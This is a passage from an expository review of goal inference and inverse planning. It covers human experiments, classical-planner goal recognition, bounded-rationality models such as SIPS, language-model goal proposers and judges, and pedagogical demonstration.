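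In the first experiment, 16 people watched dots move around a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. They read that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Goals A and B were always in the upper and lower right corners, C moved between trials, and a wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was.

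The ratings depended on what the alien could have done as well as what it did. When the wall was solid, an alien going around the top could have been heading for A or B, and people rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap, the same path made B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw each complete path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien take up to four paths to a single goal and then rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. One route was direct, and the other passed through a point the alien might have been visiting on purpose.

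Baker and colleagues tested three assumptions about goals and a simple rule that uses only the latest step. The table shows each one's correlation with people's average ratings, estimated in a way that guards against overfitting.

| Assumption | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
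| A fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as inverse planning in the first experiment because most paths clearly favored one goal. It failed when the latest step fitted A and B equally well but the alien had earlier gone around the wall instead of through the gap. In that case, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule predicted about equal ratings.

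No single assumption did best throughout. Allowing the goal to change explained sudden turns but predicted the next route poorly, because the goal might change again. Subgoals are also risky, since a learner can explain any path perfectly by adding enough of them. Bayesian inference limits this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so the learner infers a subgoal only when it explains a long detour or the same detour from several starting points. People's ratings followed the same pattern.

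These results are good evidence that people's judgements resemble inverse planning when they know which goals are possible. They don't show how often such judgements are right in ordinary life, where people aren't given a list of possible goals.

### Goal recognition with classical planners

Baker and colleagues' method needs the value of every action in every state for every goal, which is impractical for large problems. Researchers in *goal recognition* try to identify, from part of an agent's behaviour, which of several goals it is pursuing. They avoid computing all those action values by using a *classical planner*, which searches for an efficient sequence of actions from a known starting state to a goal.

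In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed that two runs of a planner are enough for each goal G. The first finds the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O in the right order, c(G, O). The second finds the cost of the cheapest plan that does not, c(G, not O). The probability of the observations is then

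P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β[c(G, O) − c(G, not O)])).

A goal makes the observations probable if avoiding those actions would have cost the agent more.

In one of their examples, an agent that can't move diagonally takes its first step upwards. Goal M is directly above the start, L is above and to the left, and R is above and to the right. All three have a shortest route that begins with a step up, but a different first step would lengthen the route only for M, by 2 steps, because the agent would have to step aside and come back. With β = 1, the probability of the step up is 0.88 under M and 0.5 under each of the others. If the three goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing this step raises M's probability to 0.47 and lowers the others' to 0.27 each.

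The year before, Ramírez and Geffner had kept only the goals for which the observed actions were part of an optimal plan, so one wasted step could rule out every goal. With the new formula, a wasted step only lowers a goal's probability, and the planner can fill in actions that the learner did not see.

They tested it in six domains, including stacking lettered blocks into words, delivering packages and attacking computer servers, with 15 problems for each setting. With an optimal planner and half of the agent's actions, the true goal always ranked as the most likely or tied for first. With only a tenth of the actions, this was true in 75 to 100 per cent of problems, though ties were common. In the block domain, where a tenth of a typical plan is one action, an average of 6 of the 20 words tied for first.

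Accuracy depends on good estimates of cost. With half the actions observed in the block domain, the optimal planner took about 24 minutes per problem. A faster planner that improved its plans for up to four minutes did equally well. A greedy planner that stopped at its first plan took 53 seconds, but ranked the true word among the most likely only 54 per cent of the time. In the server domain, the greedy planner took 4 seconds and always ranked the true goal among the most likely.

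The method assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that both agent and learner know the starting state. It also considers only an optimal plan of each kind. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one of them contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives planning problems of this sort to language models without special training. In one of its block-stacking examples, a model rated all the goals equally likely after a single action. In another, after block A was placed on S and C on A, the model picked the goal that included this stack. Comparing the costs of plans can give some evidence about the goal even after the first action.

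### Tutors who plan badly or fail

An optimal planner is a poor model of someone who doesn't know the best route to their goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent in a maze with locked doors and three coloured gems, where each key works only once. The agent should collect two more keys before using the one it has, but it opens a door that brings it closer to the blue gem and gets stuck. No plan that includes this mistake reaches the blue gem, so Ramírez and Geffner's formula would give that goal a probability of zero, even though a person watching would probably guess that the agent wanted it.

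Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a tutor who looks ahead for a limited time, acts on an incomplete plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The amount of searching varies at random, and the search itself is somewhat random, though it favours states that seem close to the goal. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works as follows:

1. Draw a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and an empty plan.
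2. When the tutor acts, extend any plan that has run out by simulating a short search towards its goal.
3. Give more weight to hypotheses that predicted what the tutor did.
4. If a few hypotheses have nearly all the weight, drop the weakest and try variations on the rest.

This saves computation because the learner plans only as far ahead as it needs to. A failed plan can also be strong evidence for a goal if a short-sighted tutor with that goal could have made that plan.

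The experiments compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL on a mixture of optimal and flawed behaviour. Bayesian IRL represented each goal as a reward for reaching it. A second version of Bayesian IRL was also given the states the tutor would visit, which a real learner would not have in advance, and concentrated its computation on them. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the tutor's actions.

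| Task | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53, then 67 | 33, then 92 | 42, then 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74, then 74 | 33, then 33 | 44, then 80 |
| Block words (5 goals) | 78, then 91 | 42, then 56 | 73, then 96 |
| Attacks on servers (20 goals) | 65, then 87 | 5, then 5 | 94, then 100 |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL was no better than chance in two tasks because it had not finished computing its values after 250,000 rounds. SIPS therefore has a clear advantage in computation, averaging 28 seconds per step in the server task against 1,069 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. The case for its model of the tutor is weaker. The version with advance knowledge started behind SIPS in three tasks but had overtaken it in all three by the later stage, and the flawed behaviour in this test came from the same kind of planner that SIPS assumes.

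Better evidence for the model comes from a comparison with eight people, who judged ten trajectories in the gem maze, six of them flawed or failed. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge. In one trajectory, the tutor turned back for a key it needed only for the blue gem. People's judgements and SIPS's probabilities shifted to the blue gem, but Bayesian IRL kept favouring the yellow one, because it assumes random errors in single actions, which make it fairly probable that a tutor will undo its own steps. In another test, five people controlled the agent themselves. After three quarters of their actions, SIPS identified their goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the block task.

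*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) extends SIPS to infer the tutor's beliefs and preferences along with the goal.

Tutors can also have habits that don't come from poor planning. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who can reach a grocery store by going east and then north, or north and then east. The routes take equally long, but this person always goes north first to walk through a park. One day they set out east. A learner that assumes only efficiency can't rule out either the store or their workplace in the southeast, while one that accounts for the habit infers the workplace.

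Elhadad and colleagues therefore learn a policy for each goal from earlier demonstrations and choose the goal whose policy best matches the new behaviour. They measured accuracy with the F₁ score, which balances missed goals against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When tutors in a small grid followed habitual routes, their method scored close to 1, while a method that had learned optimal behaviour for each goal scored 0.3 to 0.5. When the tutors took inefficient paths, their method scored about 0.1 to 0.3 higher than the other. With clean, optimal demonstrations for a robot arm, it did no better than the other method and sometimes slightly worse.

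The drawback is that someone must supply demonstrations for every goal and label each one with its goal. These labels give the learner the kind of information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed it could not get from behaviour alone.

### What goals gain and lose

Restricting the learner to goals removes much of the ambiguity in inferring reward functions. If every goal gives a reward of 1 on success, the learner no longer has to infer the scale of the rewards or how they are spread along a path. It also no longer has to consider that the tutor hates everything it does, unless the designer includes avoidance goals. The designer has ruled out these explanations in advance, rather than the learner ruling them out by observing the tutor, so the learner will be wrong if one of them is true.

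A goal is also easier to reuse, even by a robot with a different body. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) adds that goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon without getting injured will change their training after learning that stretching helps.

Policies do not combine as well as goals do. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat has learned two paths to a large piece of cheese, one via a small blue piece and the other via a small pink one. Averaging the paths might send it straight to the large piece, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the goals and then plans a path, it can collect all three.

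But a goal leaves out how large a penalty the tutor would accept to reach it. In the orange-tile example, both routes reach the exit, so a learner that infers only "reach the exit" will take the short route and cross the tile. It may also treat the tutor's detour as a mistake. The learner needs some assumption about penalties even to recognise the goal, as the walk through the park shows, but a goal can't represent what the detour revealed about them.

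A goal also doesn't specify which failures are worse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid with a goal in one cell and fire in another. An agent that never moves and an agent that walks into the fire both fail to reach the goal, yet most designers would prefer the first. A tutor might also care about a deadline, or accept a nearer target if the main one takes too long. A reward function can represent some of these preferences numerically.

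### When one demonstration meets several goals

A demonstration can be ambiguous even when the list of possible goals is short, because a single trajectory may achieve more than one of them. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues describe a red and a green block close together on a table, with a blue block further away. The tutor moves the blue block next to the green one, and it ends up close to the red one too. The tutor may have wanted blue near green, blue near red, or both. If the policies for two goals would produce these actions with the same probability, the product in the posterior is the same for both, and repeating the demonstration doesn't help distinguish them.

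Demonstrations can help the learner distinguish between two goals if one is more demanding. Suppose the blue block can go in two equally good places beside the green block, and only one of them is also close to the red block. A tutor who only wants blue near green picks the place near both blocks half the time, while a tutor who wants blue near both always picks it. From equal priors, one demonstration of that choice raises the probability of the more demanding goal to 2/3, and a second raises it to 4/5. This will sometimes mislead the learner, since a tutor with the simpler goal may pick that place twice by chance. Ramírez and Geffner note the same effect in their method, where the true goal can rank below another that predicts the observed actions better.

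A demonstration with a different starting position or method can distinguish between the goals. If the tutor instead moves the green block to the blue one, the red block stays behind and is no longer close to either.

### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

Reward functions are more flexible than goals, but they also have limits. Researchers call ordinary reward functions *Markov* because they ignore everything before the current step. Abel and colleagues asked which tasks these functions can express. One kind of task they studied is a set of acceptable policies, which a reward function expresses if every acceptable policy earns more reward than every unacceptable one.

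They prove that some tasks have no such reward function. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it can press a red or a green button. The task is to always press one color in the first room and the other color in the second. Let x_r and x_g be the total return from always pressing red or green in the first room, and y_r and y_g the same for the second. The acceptable policies earn x_r + y_g and x_g + y_r, and the unacceptable ones earn x_r + y_r and x_g + y_g. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

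If tutors demonstrate both acceptable policies, a learner that infers a reward function may conclude that both buttons are equally good in both rooms. If it then picks a button at random in each room, it will fail the task half the time.

"Always move in the same direction" is impossible to express for a similar reason when the state records only the agent's position. The right move depends on the agent's previous direction, so adding that direction to the state solves the problem. *Reward machines* do this more generally by tracking the relevant events, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this memory turns a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one. In its mining example, the final reward is 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 for platinum. A learner watching a tutor has to work out which past events matter.

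Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small environments and found that inexpressible tasks were common, especially when the acceptable policies differed greatly. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, which also makes it harder for a learner to reuse what it has inferred.

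Abel and Ho describe a more general result from 2023 by Bowling and colleagues. Under certain assumptions about how preferences between policies relate to their outcomes, a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. Four are the standard requirements of expected utility theory, such as consistency in ranking options, and the fifth concerns the effect of time.

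### Inferring a program instead of a goal

Some behaviour is easier to describe as a procedure than as the pursuit of a goal. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a driver who sees someone step onto a crossing expects them to do what people usually do there, and doesn't need to know where they are going. Their method, ROTE, infers a program for the agent's behaviour and does not try to infer its goal.

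A language model reads a record of what the agent saw and did, and writes many short Python programs that might have produced it. Each program λ predicts one action at every step. To allow for errors, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. It then computes

P(λ | history) ∝ P(λ) Π P(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ),

where oᵢ is what the agent observed at step i. This is the goal posterior with a program in place of the goal. Shorter programs have a higher prior probability, and ROTE predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the most probable programs.

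Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid with coloured blocks, where agents followed one of ten procedures, such as patrolling or collecting all the green blocks. ROTE predicted their actions better than a language model that guessed the next action directly, behavioural cloning, and a method that used a language model to propose goals and beliefs for inverse planning. It also did best when ten people acted out the procedures. It was about as accurate as 25 people who made the same kind of predictions, though people were better at anticipating a clockwise patrol or an agent moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The programs still predicted actions in new layouts without further observation, but less accurately.

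In a household simulator, ROTE was again the most accurate method, this time at predicting a robot assistant's next high-level action. But requiring its programs to follow a fixed set of internal states made its predictions much worse there. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such varied tasks better. Their experiments did not include SIPS or a classical planner, so they don't show how ROTE compares with the methods that infer goals most accurately.

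A program can record what a goal leaves out, such as the order of steps or a rule to turn back at a wall. It can express "always move in the same direction" by storing the direction of the first move. But an accurate program may not be enough for a learner designed to help the tutor. If the program is "carry each toy to a chair" and someone removes the chairs, the learner can't determine from the program whether the tutor wanted the toys off the floor or on chairs.

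*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses programs to describe the tutor's intent, including subgoals, their order and constraints on how to achieve them. It evaluates each program by how probable the demonstration would be if a planner with limited abilities were trying to carry out that program.

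## Can a learner infer goals that were not listed in advance?

The posterior in the previous section divides a total probability of 1 among the goals on the learner's list, so a goal that isn't on the list has probability 0 whatever the tutor does. In the grid from that section, the tutor started in the lower left corner, with goal A in the upper right and goal B in the lower right. Suppose the tutor wants to reach the upper left corner, which the learner hasn't listed, and takes three steps up. A tutor heading for A would do this with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, and a tutor heading for B with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the learner becomes 99 per cent sure of A. If the list had included the upper left corner, and a tutor heading there took each step up with probability 0.9, that goal would have a probability of 0.85 and A would have 0.15.

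Adding "some other goal" to the list doesn't help much, because the learner would need to know how a tutor with that goal acts. If the learner assumes the tutor moves at random, up half the time and right half the time, this entry predicts the path exactly as well as A does.

A designer could list every cell of a grid as a possible goal, but not everything a person might want in a kitchen. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* that the same ingredients can go into countless recipes. A learner that can describe goals in short sentences can write its own list of possible goals, including ones no designer thought of.

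### Two early proposals

Sigaud and colleagues cited two papers as first attempts to describe a demonstration's goal in words. Both papers describe agents trained to follow written requests, and neither tested whether a learner could infer an unstated goal by watching.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) used demonstrations that came with their goals. Each demonstration was a route through a photographed building, paired with a human-written instruction that averaged 29 words. The method extends AIRL, an adversarial method that recovers a reward function, by adding the written goal as an input to the policy and to both parts of the reward function.

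Another network, the goal generator, learns from the same pairs in reverse, taking a route and producing an instruction. It can produce several instructions for one route, because people describe the same behaviour differently. Zhou and Small used it to create more training data. It generated two new instructions for every demonstration, as well as descriptions of the learner's own attempts, so that failed ones could also be used for training. The learner then practised on these new goals.

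The learner succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the right place. It did so in 53 per cent of attempts in buildings it knew from training, compared with 45 per cent without the goal generator and 44.5 per cent for behavioural cloning. In new buildings it succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts, or 49 per cent when it first trained on generated descriptions of 15,000 walks through those buildings. The generated instructions were clearly useful for training, but these scores don't measure how often the instructions captured the walker's goal, which an accurate description of the route can leave out.

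The second paper, *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021), reverses the roles, so the learner acts and the teacher describes what it did. This suits teachers who can't operate a robot but can describe what they see. The learner receives a request, attempts it and gets a description of what it did, with no reward or correction. It then trains itself to repeat the attempt when given the description as a request. If the request was "turn right, walk to the kitchen" and the description is "turn right, walk to the bedroom", the learner has failed, but it now has an example of what "turn right" means.

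In the navigation task, this learner succeeded in 31.9 per cent of test cases. An imitation learner that received the correct actions succeeded in 32.0 per cent, and the better of two reinforcement learners in 20.5 per cent. In a word-editing task, the scores were 89, 93 and 0 per cent, in the same order. Learning from descriptions took about five to nine times as many episodes as imitation. The teachers were programs trained on requests written by people.

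The word-editing task also shows that a description can be as ambiguous as a demonstration. If the learner turns "embolden" into "emboldec", the teacher might describe this as replacing every n with c or as replacing the last letter with c. Nguyen and colleagues therefore showed the teacher the same edit applied to several words. If the edit also turns "now" into "cow", only the first description fits.

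### Proposing candidates

A language model can help infer a goal by proposing candidates or by evaluating how well each one explains the tutor's actions. Either step can fail even if the other works. For example, accurate evaluation can't identify the right goal if it was never proposed. ROTE, from the previous section, uses a language model to propose programs and Bayes' theorem to evaluate them.

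Ghose and colleagues use language models for both jobs in BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference). A person and a robot take turns in a kitchen, and the person says roughly what they want, such as "something sweet and healthy". At each step, the robot does the following:

1. A language model condenses the person's preferences and actions so far into one sentence.
2. A language model proposes dishes the person might be making, adding new ones and dropping those that no longer fit. It also scores how well each matches the actions and preferences.
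3. If the robot is uncertain enough, it asks a question.
4. The robot looks a few actions ahead, using a language model's ratings of how relevant each action is to the likely dishes, and carries out the first action of the best sequence.

In step 3, the robot measures its uncertainty by the entropy H = −Σ p(g) log p(g). With n goals, H reaches its maximum, log n, when all are equally likely. The robot asks a question when H > C log n, where C represents how disruptive an interruption would be. C is highest just after a question and gradually falls to a minimum. The robot picks the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most. For example, fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait both contain fruit, so if those are the likely goals, the robot would ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

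Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated trials in which a simulated person stated two preferences and cooked one of 30 recipes without mistakes. The robot did not have the list of recipes. The table shows how often the robot's guesses were right over the course of a trial and how many unnecessary steps the robot took.

| Method | First guess right (%) | Among first three (%) | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
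| Small language model alone | 56.4 | 87.3 | 13.1 |
| Large language model alone | 45.4 | 74.9 | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8 | 87.3 | 11.8 |
| Dialogue only | 56.7 | 89.8 | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5 | 98.1 | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2 | 98.8 | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9 | 98.9 | 3.1 |

When BALI asked no questions, its first guess was right less than one percentage point more often than that of the dialogue method, which ignores the person's actions. Combining actions with language helped much more with getting the right dish into the top three guesses. BALI also took far fewer unnecessary steps, partly because it plans ahead and the dialogue method does not. Most of the improvement in the first guess came from asking roughly two questions per trial. Questions belong to the social channel, so this is weak evidence that the robot could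 infer the dish by watching.

Two other results make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. With questions, the last wrong guess reportedly came 6 to 7 per cent of the way through a trial on average, which would make the first guess right more than 90 per cent of the time. The right recipe was among the robot's first three guesses less often when it had the list of 30 recipes (89 per cent of the time without questions). A free-form guess may be vaguer than a list entry, and so easier to count as correct. The list did help the robot act, reducing the extra steps from 4.9 to 1.9.

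Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI with a real robot arm and three people. In one trial, a person asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie. The robot started blending before all the ingredients were there.

If a tutor says nothing, the learner has only the video from which to infer the goal. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) uses two models that take video and text as input. Given a clip and a question about what someone in it intends, the first model proposes up to five answers and the second picks one. Both were trained on IntentQA, a dataset that pairs each clip with a question and five possible answers, one of them marked correct. The first model was trained to produce all five answers, including the wrong ones, and the second to choose among them.

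When given the five candidate answers, the system chose correctly in 85 per cent of test cases, compared with 58 per cent for the best earlier system and 78 per cent for people. But this tests only the second model, which chooses among the candidates, because the dataset supplies them. Rahimi and colleagues also had the system propose its own candidates and measured how closely its final answer resembled the correct one. An off-the-shelf model with no extra training did slightly better on all four measures, including similarity of meaning (41.0 against 34.7), although it was half the size of the model that proposed the candidates.

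Proposing candidates worked better than training a model to answer directly. Direct training reduced the overlap in wording with the correct answers from 19.8 to 13.2 per cent, whereas the two-stage system reached 19.2 per cent. These measures can penalise a correct intention that is worded differently, so they are a rough guide to how often the system was right.

### Judging candidates

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tests only the second job. Each model receives a description of a planning problem, a list of goals that always includes the true one, and some of the agent's actions, and must assign each goal a probability. The problems involve stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and operating dock robots, with about 14 candidate goals on average. The comparison method uses *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include.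 It ranks highest the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed.

A method is accurate if it ranks the true goal first, even if other goals tie with it. Because a method could always be accurate by tying every goal for first, the study also reports precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals tied for first.

| Method | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Accuracy, all actions | Precision, 10% of actions | Precision, all actions |
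|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

GPT-OSS, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, was about as good as the landmark method when given every action. With a tenth of the actions, it was more accurate but less precise, because it named almost five goals on average. In its explanations, it often worked out where the actions had left the blocks and compared the result with each goal. Qwen 3.5 often returned no answer.

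GPT-4o was no more accurate with all the actions than with a tenth of them. The study concludes that it relied on prior knowledge of such problems and failed to integrate the evidence. That is plausible, but GPT-4o also tended to favour whichever goal came first on the list, and its explanations often contradicted its scores. Either of these could keep accuracy flat without any knowledge of which goals are likely. The study also suggests that general knowledge was enough to identify the goal in the campus problems, where GPT-4o always included the true one. With a tenth of the actions, however, it named an average of 1.9 of the two candidates, so even random choices would usually have included the true goal.

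Judging an action also requires knowing what else the person could have done. In earlier experiments, researchers usually supplied these alternatives as well as the goals. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the alternatives. The model reads a short story, such as one about two people at a food truck who take bites from the same burrito, and suggests two to four other things they might have done. A second set of queries produces ratings of how far each action satisfies the pair's desire, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other.

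A probabilistic model then does the inference. The utility of an action a is

U(a) = w₁ · d · satisfaction(a) − w₂ · effort(a) − w₃ · risk(a) · (1 − I)^γ,

where d is how much the pair want the outcome, I is how intimate their relationship is, the w's are weights, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. The pair choose actions by the Boltzmann formula, and Bayes' theorem gives the probability of whichever quantities the story leaves open.

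The goal an observer infers depends on which alternative actions it considers. Suppose two colleagues are equally likely to want a burrito badly or not care about it. Eating it is worth 2 if they want it and 0 if they don't. Biting from the same burrito subtracts 2 because it is awkward, fetching a knife subtracts 1, and leaving is worth 0. They bite from the same burrito with probability 0.21 if they want it and 0.09 if they don't, so an observer who sees them do this raises its estimate that they want it from 0.50 to 0.70. If the language model fails to suggest the knife as an alternative, the two probabilities become 0.50 and 0.12, and the observer's estimate rises to 0.81 instead.

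Chen and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the judgements of 1,554 people in six experiments, using 16 stories about food and 16 about things such as shared beds, sweaty towels and personal secrets. People rated the two characters' desire, relationship or physical surroundings before and after learning what the characters did. For stories not used to fit the model, its predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the average changes in people's ratings. People took sharing as stronger evidence of desire between colleagues than between close friends, as the model predicted. A version of the model without the discomfort term could not reproduce this difference.

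All versions of the model used the same alternatives generated by the language model, so the experiments support the probabilistic part more than those alternatives. Chen and colleagues did not check whether people think of the same alternatives. The researchers also chose in advance which quantities the model would infer, so it cannot discover an unlisted goal, although it can handle an unfamiliar story.

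### Inference or prior knowledge?

A language model trained on many recipes can guess that someone boiling water wants pasta without weighing the evidence carefully. Using such knowledge is legitimate because Bayes' theorem includes the prior probability of each goal. A Bayesian learner can also overcome a bad prior. Suppose it starts out treating pasta as 99 times as likely as some unusual dish, but each of the cook's actions is five times as probable if they are making the unusual dish. Three actions multiply the odds by 125, so the learner now favours the unusual dish. A learner that ignores the actions will keep predicting pasta, and one that never proposes the unusual dish can't switch to it.

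High scores on ordinary goals don't distinguish these learners, but several controls could:

- **Hide the actions.** Whatever accuracy remains comes from prior knowledge or from clues in the question. The results on IntentQA include a system listed as "Blind GPT", a name that suggests it did not see the video. It chose correctly 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20. If it was indeed blind, much of what the earlier systems achieved on this test did not require watching anyone.
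- **Vary the amount of evidence.** Accuracy should rise as the learner sees more actions, as it did for GPT-OSS.
- **Change the names.** Replacing "boil" and "pasta" with meaningless words leaves the logic of the actions intact but removes most clues about which goals are common. Earlier studies found that language models plan much worse after such changes. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* leaves this test for future work, so GPT-OSS's improvement with more actions may still depend partly on familiar names.
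- **Remove the prior.** Chen and colleagues gave every possible value of the unknown quantities the same prior probability and compared the model with people's changes of opinion. This isolates what the action adds, although the language model's ratings still depend on general knowledge.

BALI's 30 recipes were all pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits, which a language model would probably suggest even without seeing the cook's actions. Unusual goals would test the proposer as well as the judge. For example, two cooks could begin with the same ten actions and then diverge, one making a common dish and the other an invented one. A learner that infers goals from actions should switch to the invented dish soon after the actions diverge.

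Another useful test would remove the true goal from a supplied list and check whether the learner notices that none of the remaining goals fits. The goal-recognition study and IntentQA always include the right answer, so a learner could do well on both and still be 99 per cent sure of goal A when the tutor is walking to the upper left corner, which is not on its list.

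## Do people demonstrate differently when they mean to teach?

The methods described so far assume that the tutor does the task as they would with nobody watching. A tutor who wants the learner to understand may act differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner works as efficiently as hygiene allows, but someone teaching a beginner may also make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat. A *pedagogical demonstration* is one that the tutor chooses partly for what the learner will infer from it.

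### From doing to showing

Ho and colleagues build their model of such a tutor in three steps. They start with a Boltzmann-rational tutor who is only doing the task. The probability that this tutor produces the trajectory j under the reward function R is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

P_doing(j | R) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ, R).

They then add the learner of Bayesian IRL, who assumes that the tutor is acting this way:

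P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) P(R).

Finally, they model a tutor who knows R, works out what this learner would conclude from each possible trajectory, and favours the trajectories that would make the learner most confident of R:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α.

With α = 0, the tutor picks a trajectory at random. As α grows, the tutor comes closer to always picking the most convincing one.

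Ho and colleagues analyse a small case with two goals. Suppose the tutor starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three cells wide and two high. Goal X is in the upper left corner and goal Y in the upper right, so there are two equally short paths to each. In the table, the probabilities for a tutor who is doing the task are made up but plausible, and the other values are calculated from the formulas.

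| Path | Doing, goal X | Doing, goal Y | Learner's probability of X | Showing X, α = 1 | Showing X, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Up, left | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Up, right | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Right, up | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

A tutor who is just doing the task has no reason to prefer one path to X over the other. But someone heading to Y might also sensibly go up first, then turn the wrong way by mistake. Going left first would already be a mistake for anyone who wants Y, so it is better evidence that the goal is X. Ho and colleagues prove that a tutor who is showing the task will prefer going left first whenever the probabilities have this pattern. This preference depends on the learner allowing for mistakes. If the learner thought the tutor never made mistakes, reaching X by either path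 would be conclusive evidence that X was the goal.

The third step comes from research on teaching with examples. To teach the concept "even numbers", a teacher could give the examples 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Both sets are equally probable if three numbers are drawn at random, with replacement, from the even numbers up to 1,000. But 2, 2, 2 fits the concept "the number 2" far better than it fits "even numbers", while 2, 18, 202 rules out "the number 2". Good examples have to fit the right concept and exclude others that the learner might have in mind.

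Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, put this into equations. Their teacher chooses data d for a concept h in proportion to P_learner(h | d)^α, which is Ho and colleagues' third formula with data in place of a trajectory. Their learner, however, knows that a teacher picked the data, and so uses the teacher's probabilities in Bayes' theorem:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h).

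Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, compute what the learner would infer, let the teacher respond to that, and repeat until nothing changes. Ho and colleagues stop after the teacher's first response, so their tutor assumes a learner who does not know it is being taught.

Shafto and colleagues tested their model with a game in which a teacher marks points inside or outside a hidden rectangle to help someone guess where it is. Two points in opposite corners work well if the learner draws the tightest rectangle around them. Eighteen students played the teacher and chose two points for each of 30 rectangles. Random choices would have been spread evenly, but after correction for area, the corners received 87 per cent of the points inside the rectangle. Of the points outside it, 97 per cent were in the band closest to its edge.

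### Teaching a goal and teaching a reward function

Ho and colleagues asked whether people change their demonstrations in the same way. In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Everyone read where the reward was. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group was told to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. As in the two-goal case, some paths made the goal clearer than others. For the goal in the upper right corner, for example, going up first was more informative than going right first, because another goal was in the lower right.

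The model predicted a difference between the groups for two of the goals, and each person had three trials with each goal. People who were showing took the clearer path on an average of 1.82 of the three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing the task. Reaching the goal would have been enough to show the partner where it was, so this is good evidence that people think about the path as well. However, people who were showing still took the less clear path about 40 per cent of the time.

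For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing changed direction more than once on 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for people who were not. Ho and colleagues suggest that the people showing were trying to look as if they were heading straight for a goal diagonally across the grid. The researchers tested for this difference only after noticing it in the data, so it needs confirmation.

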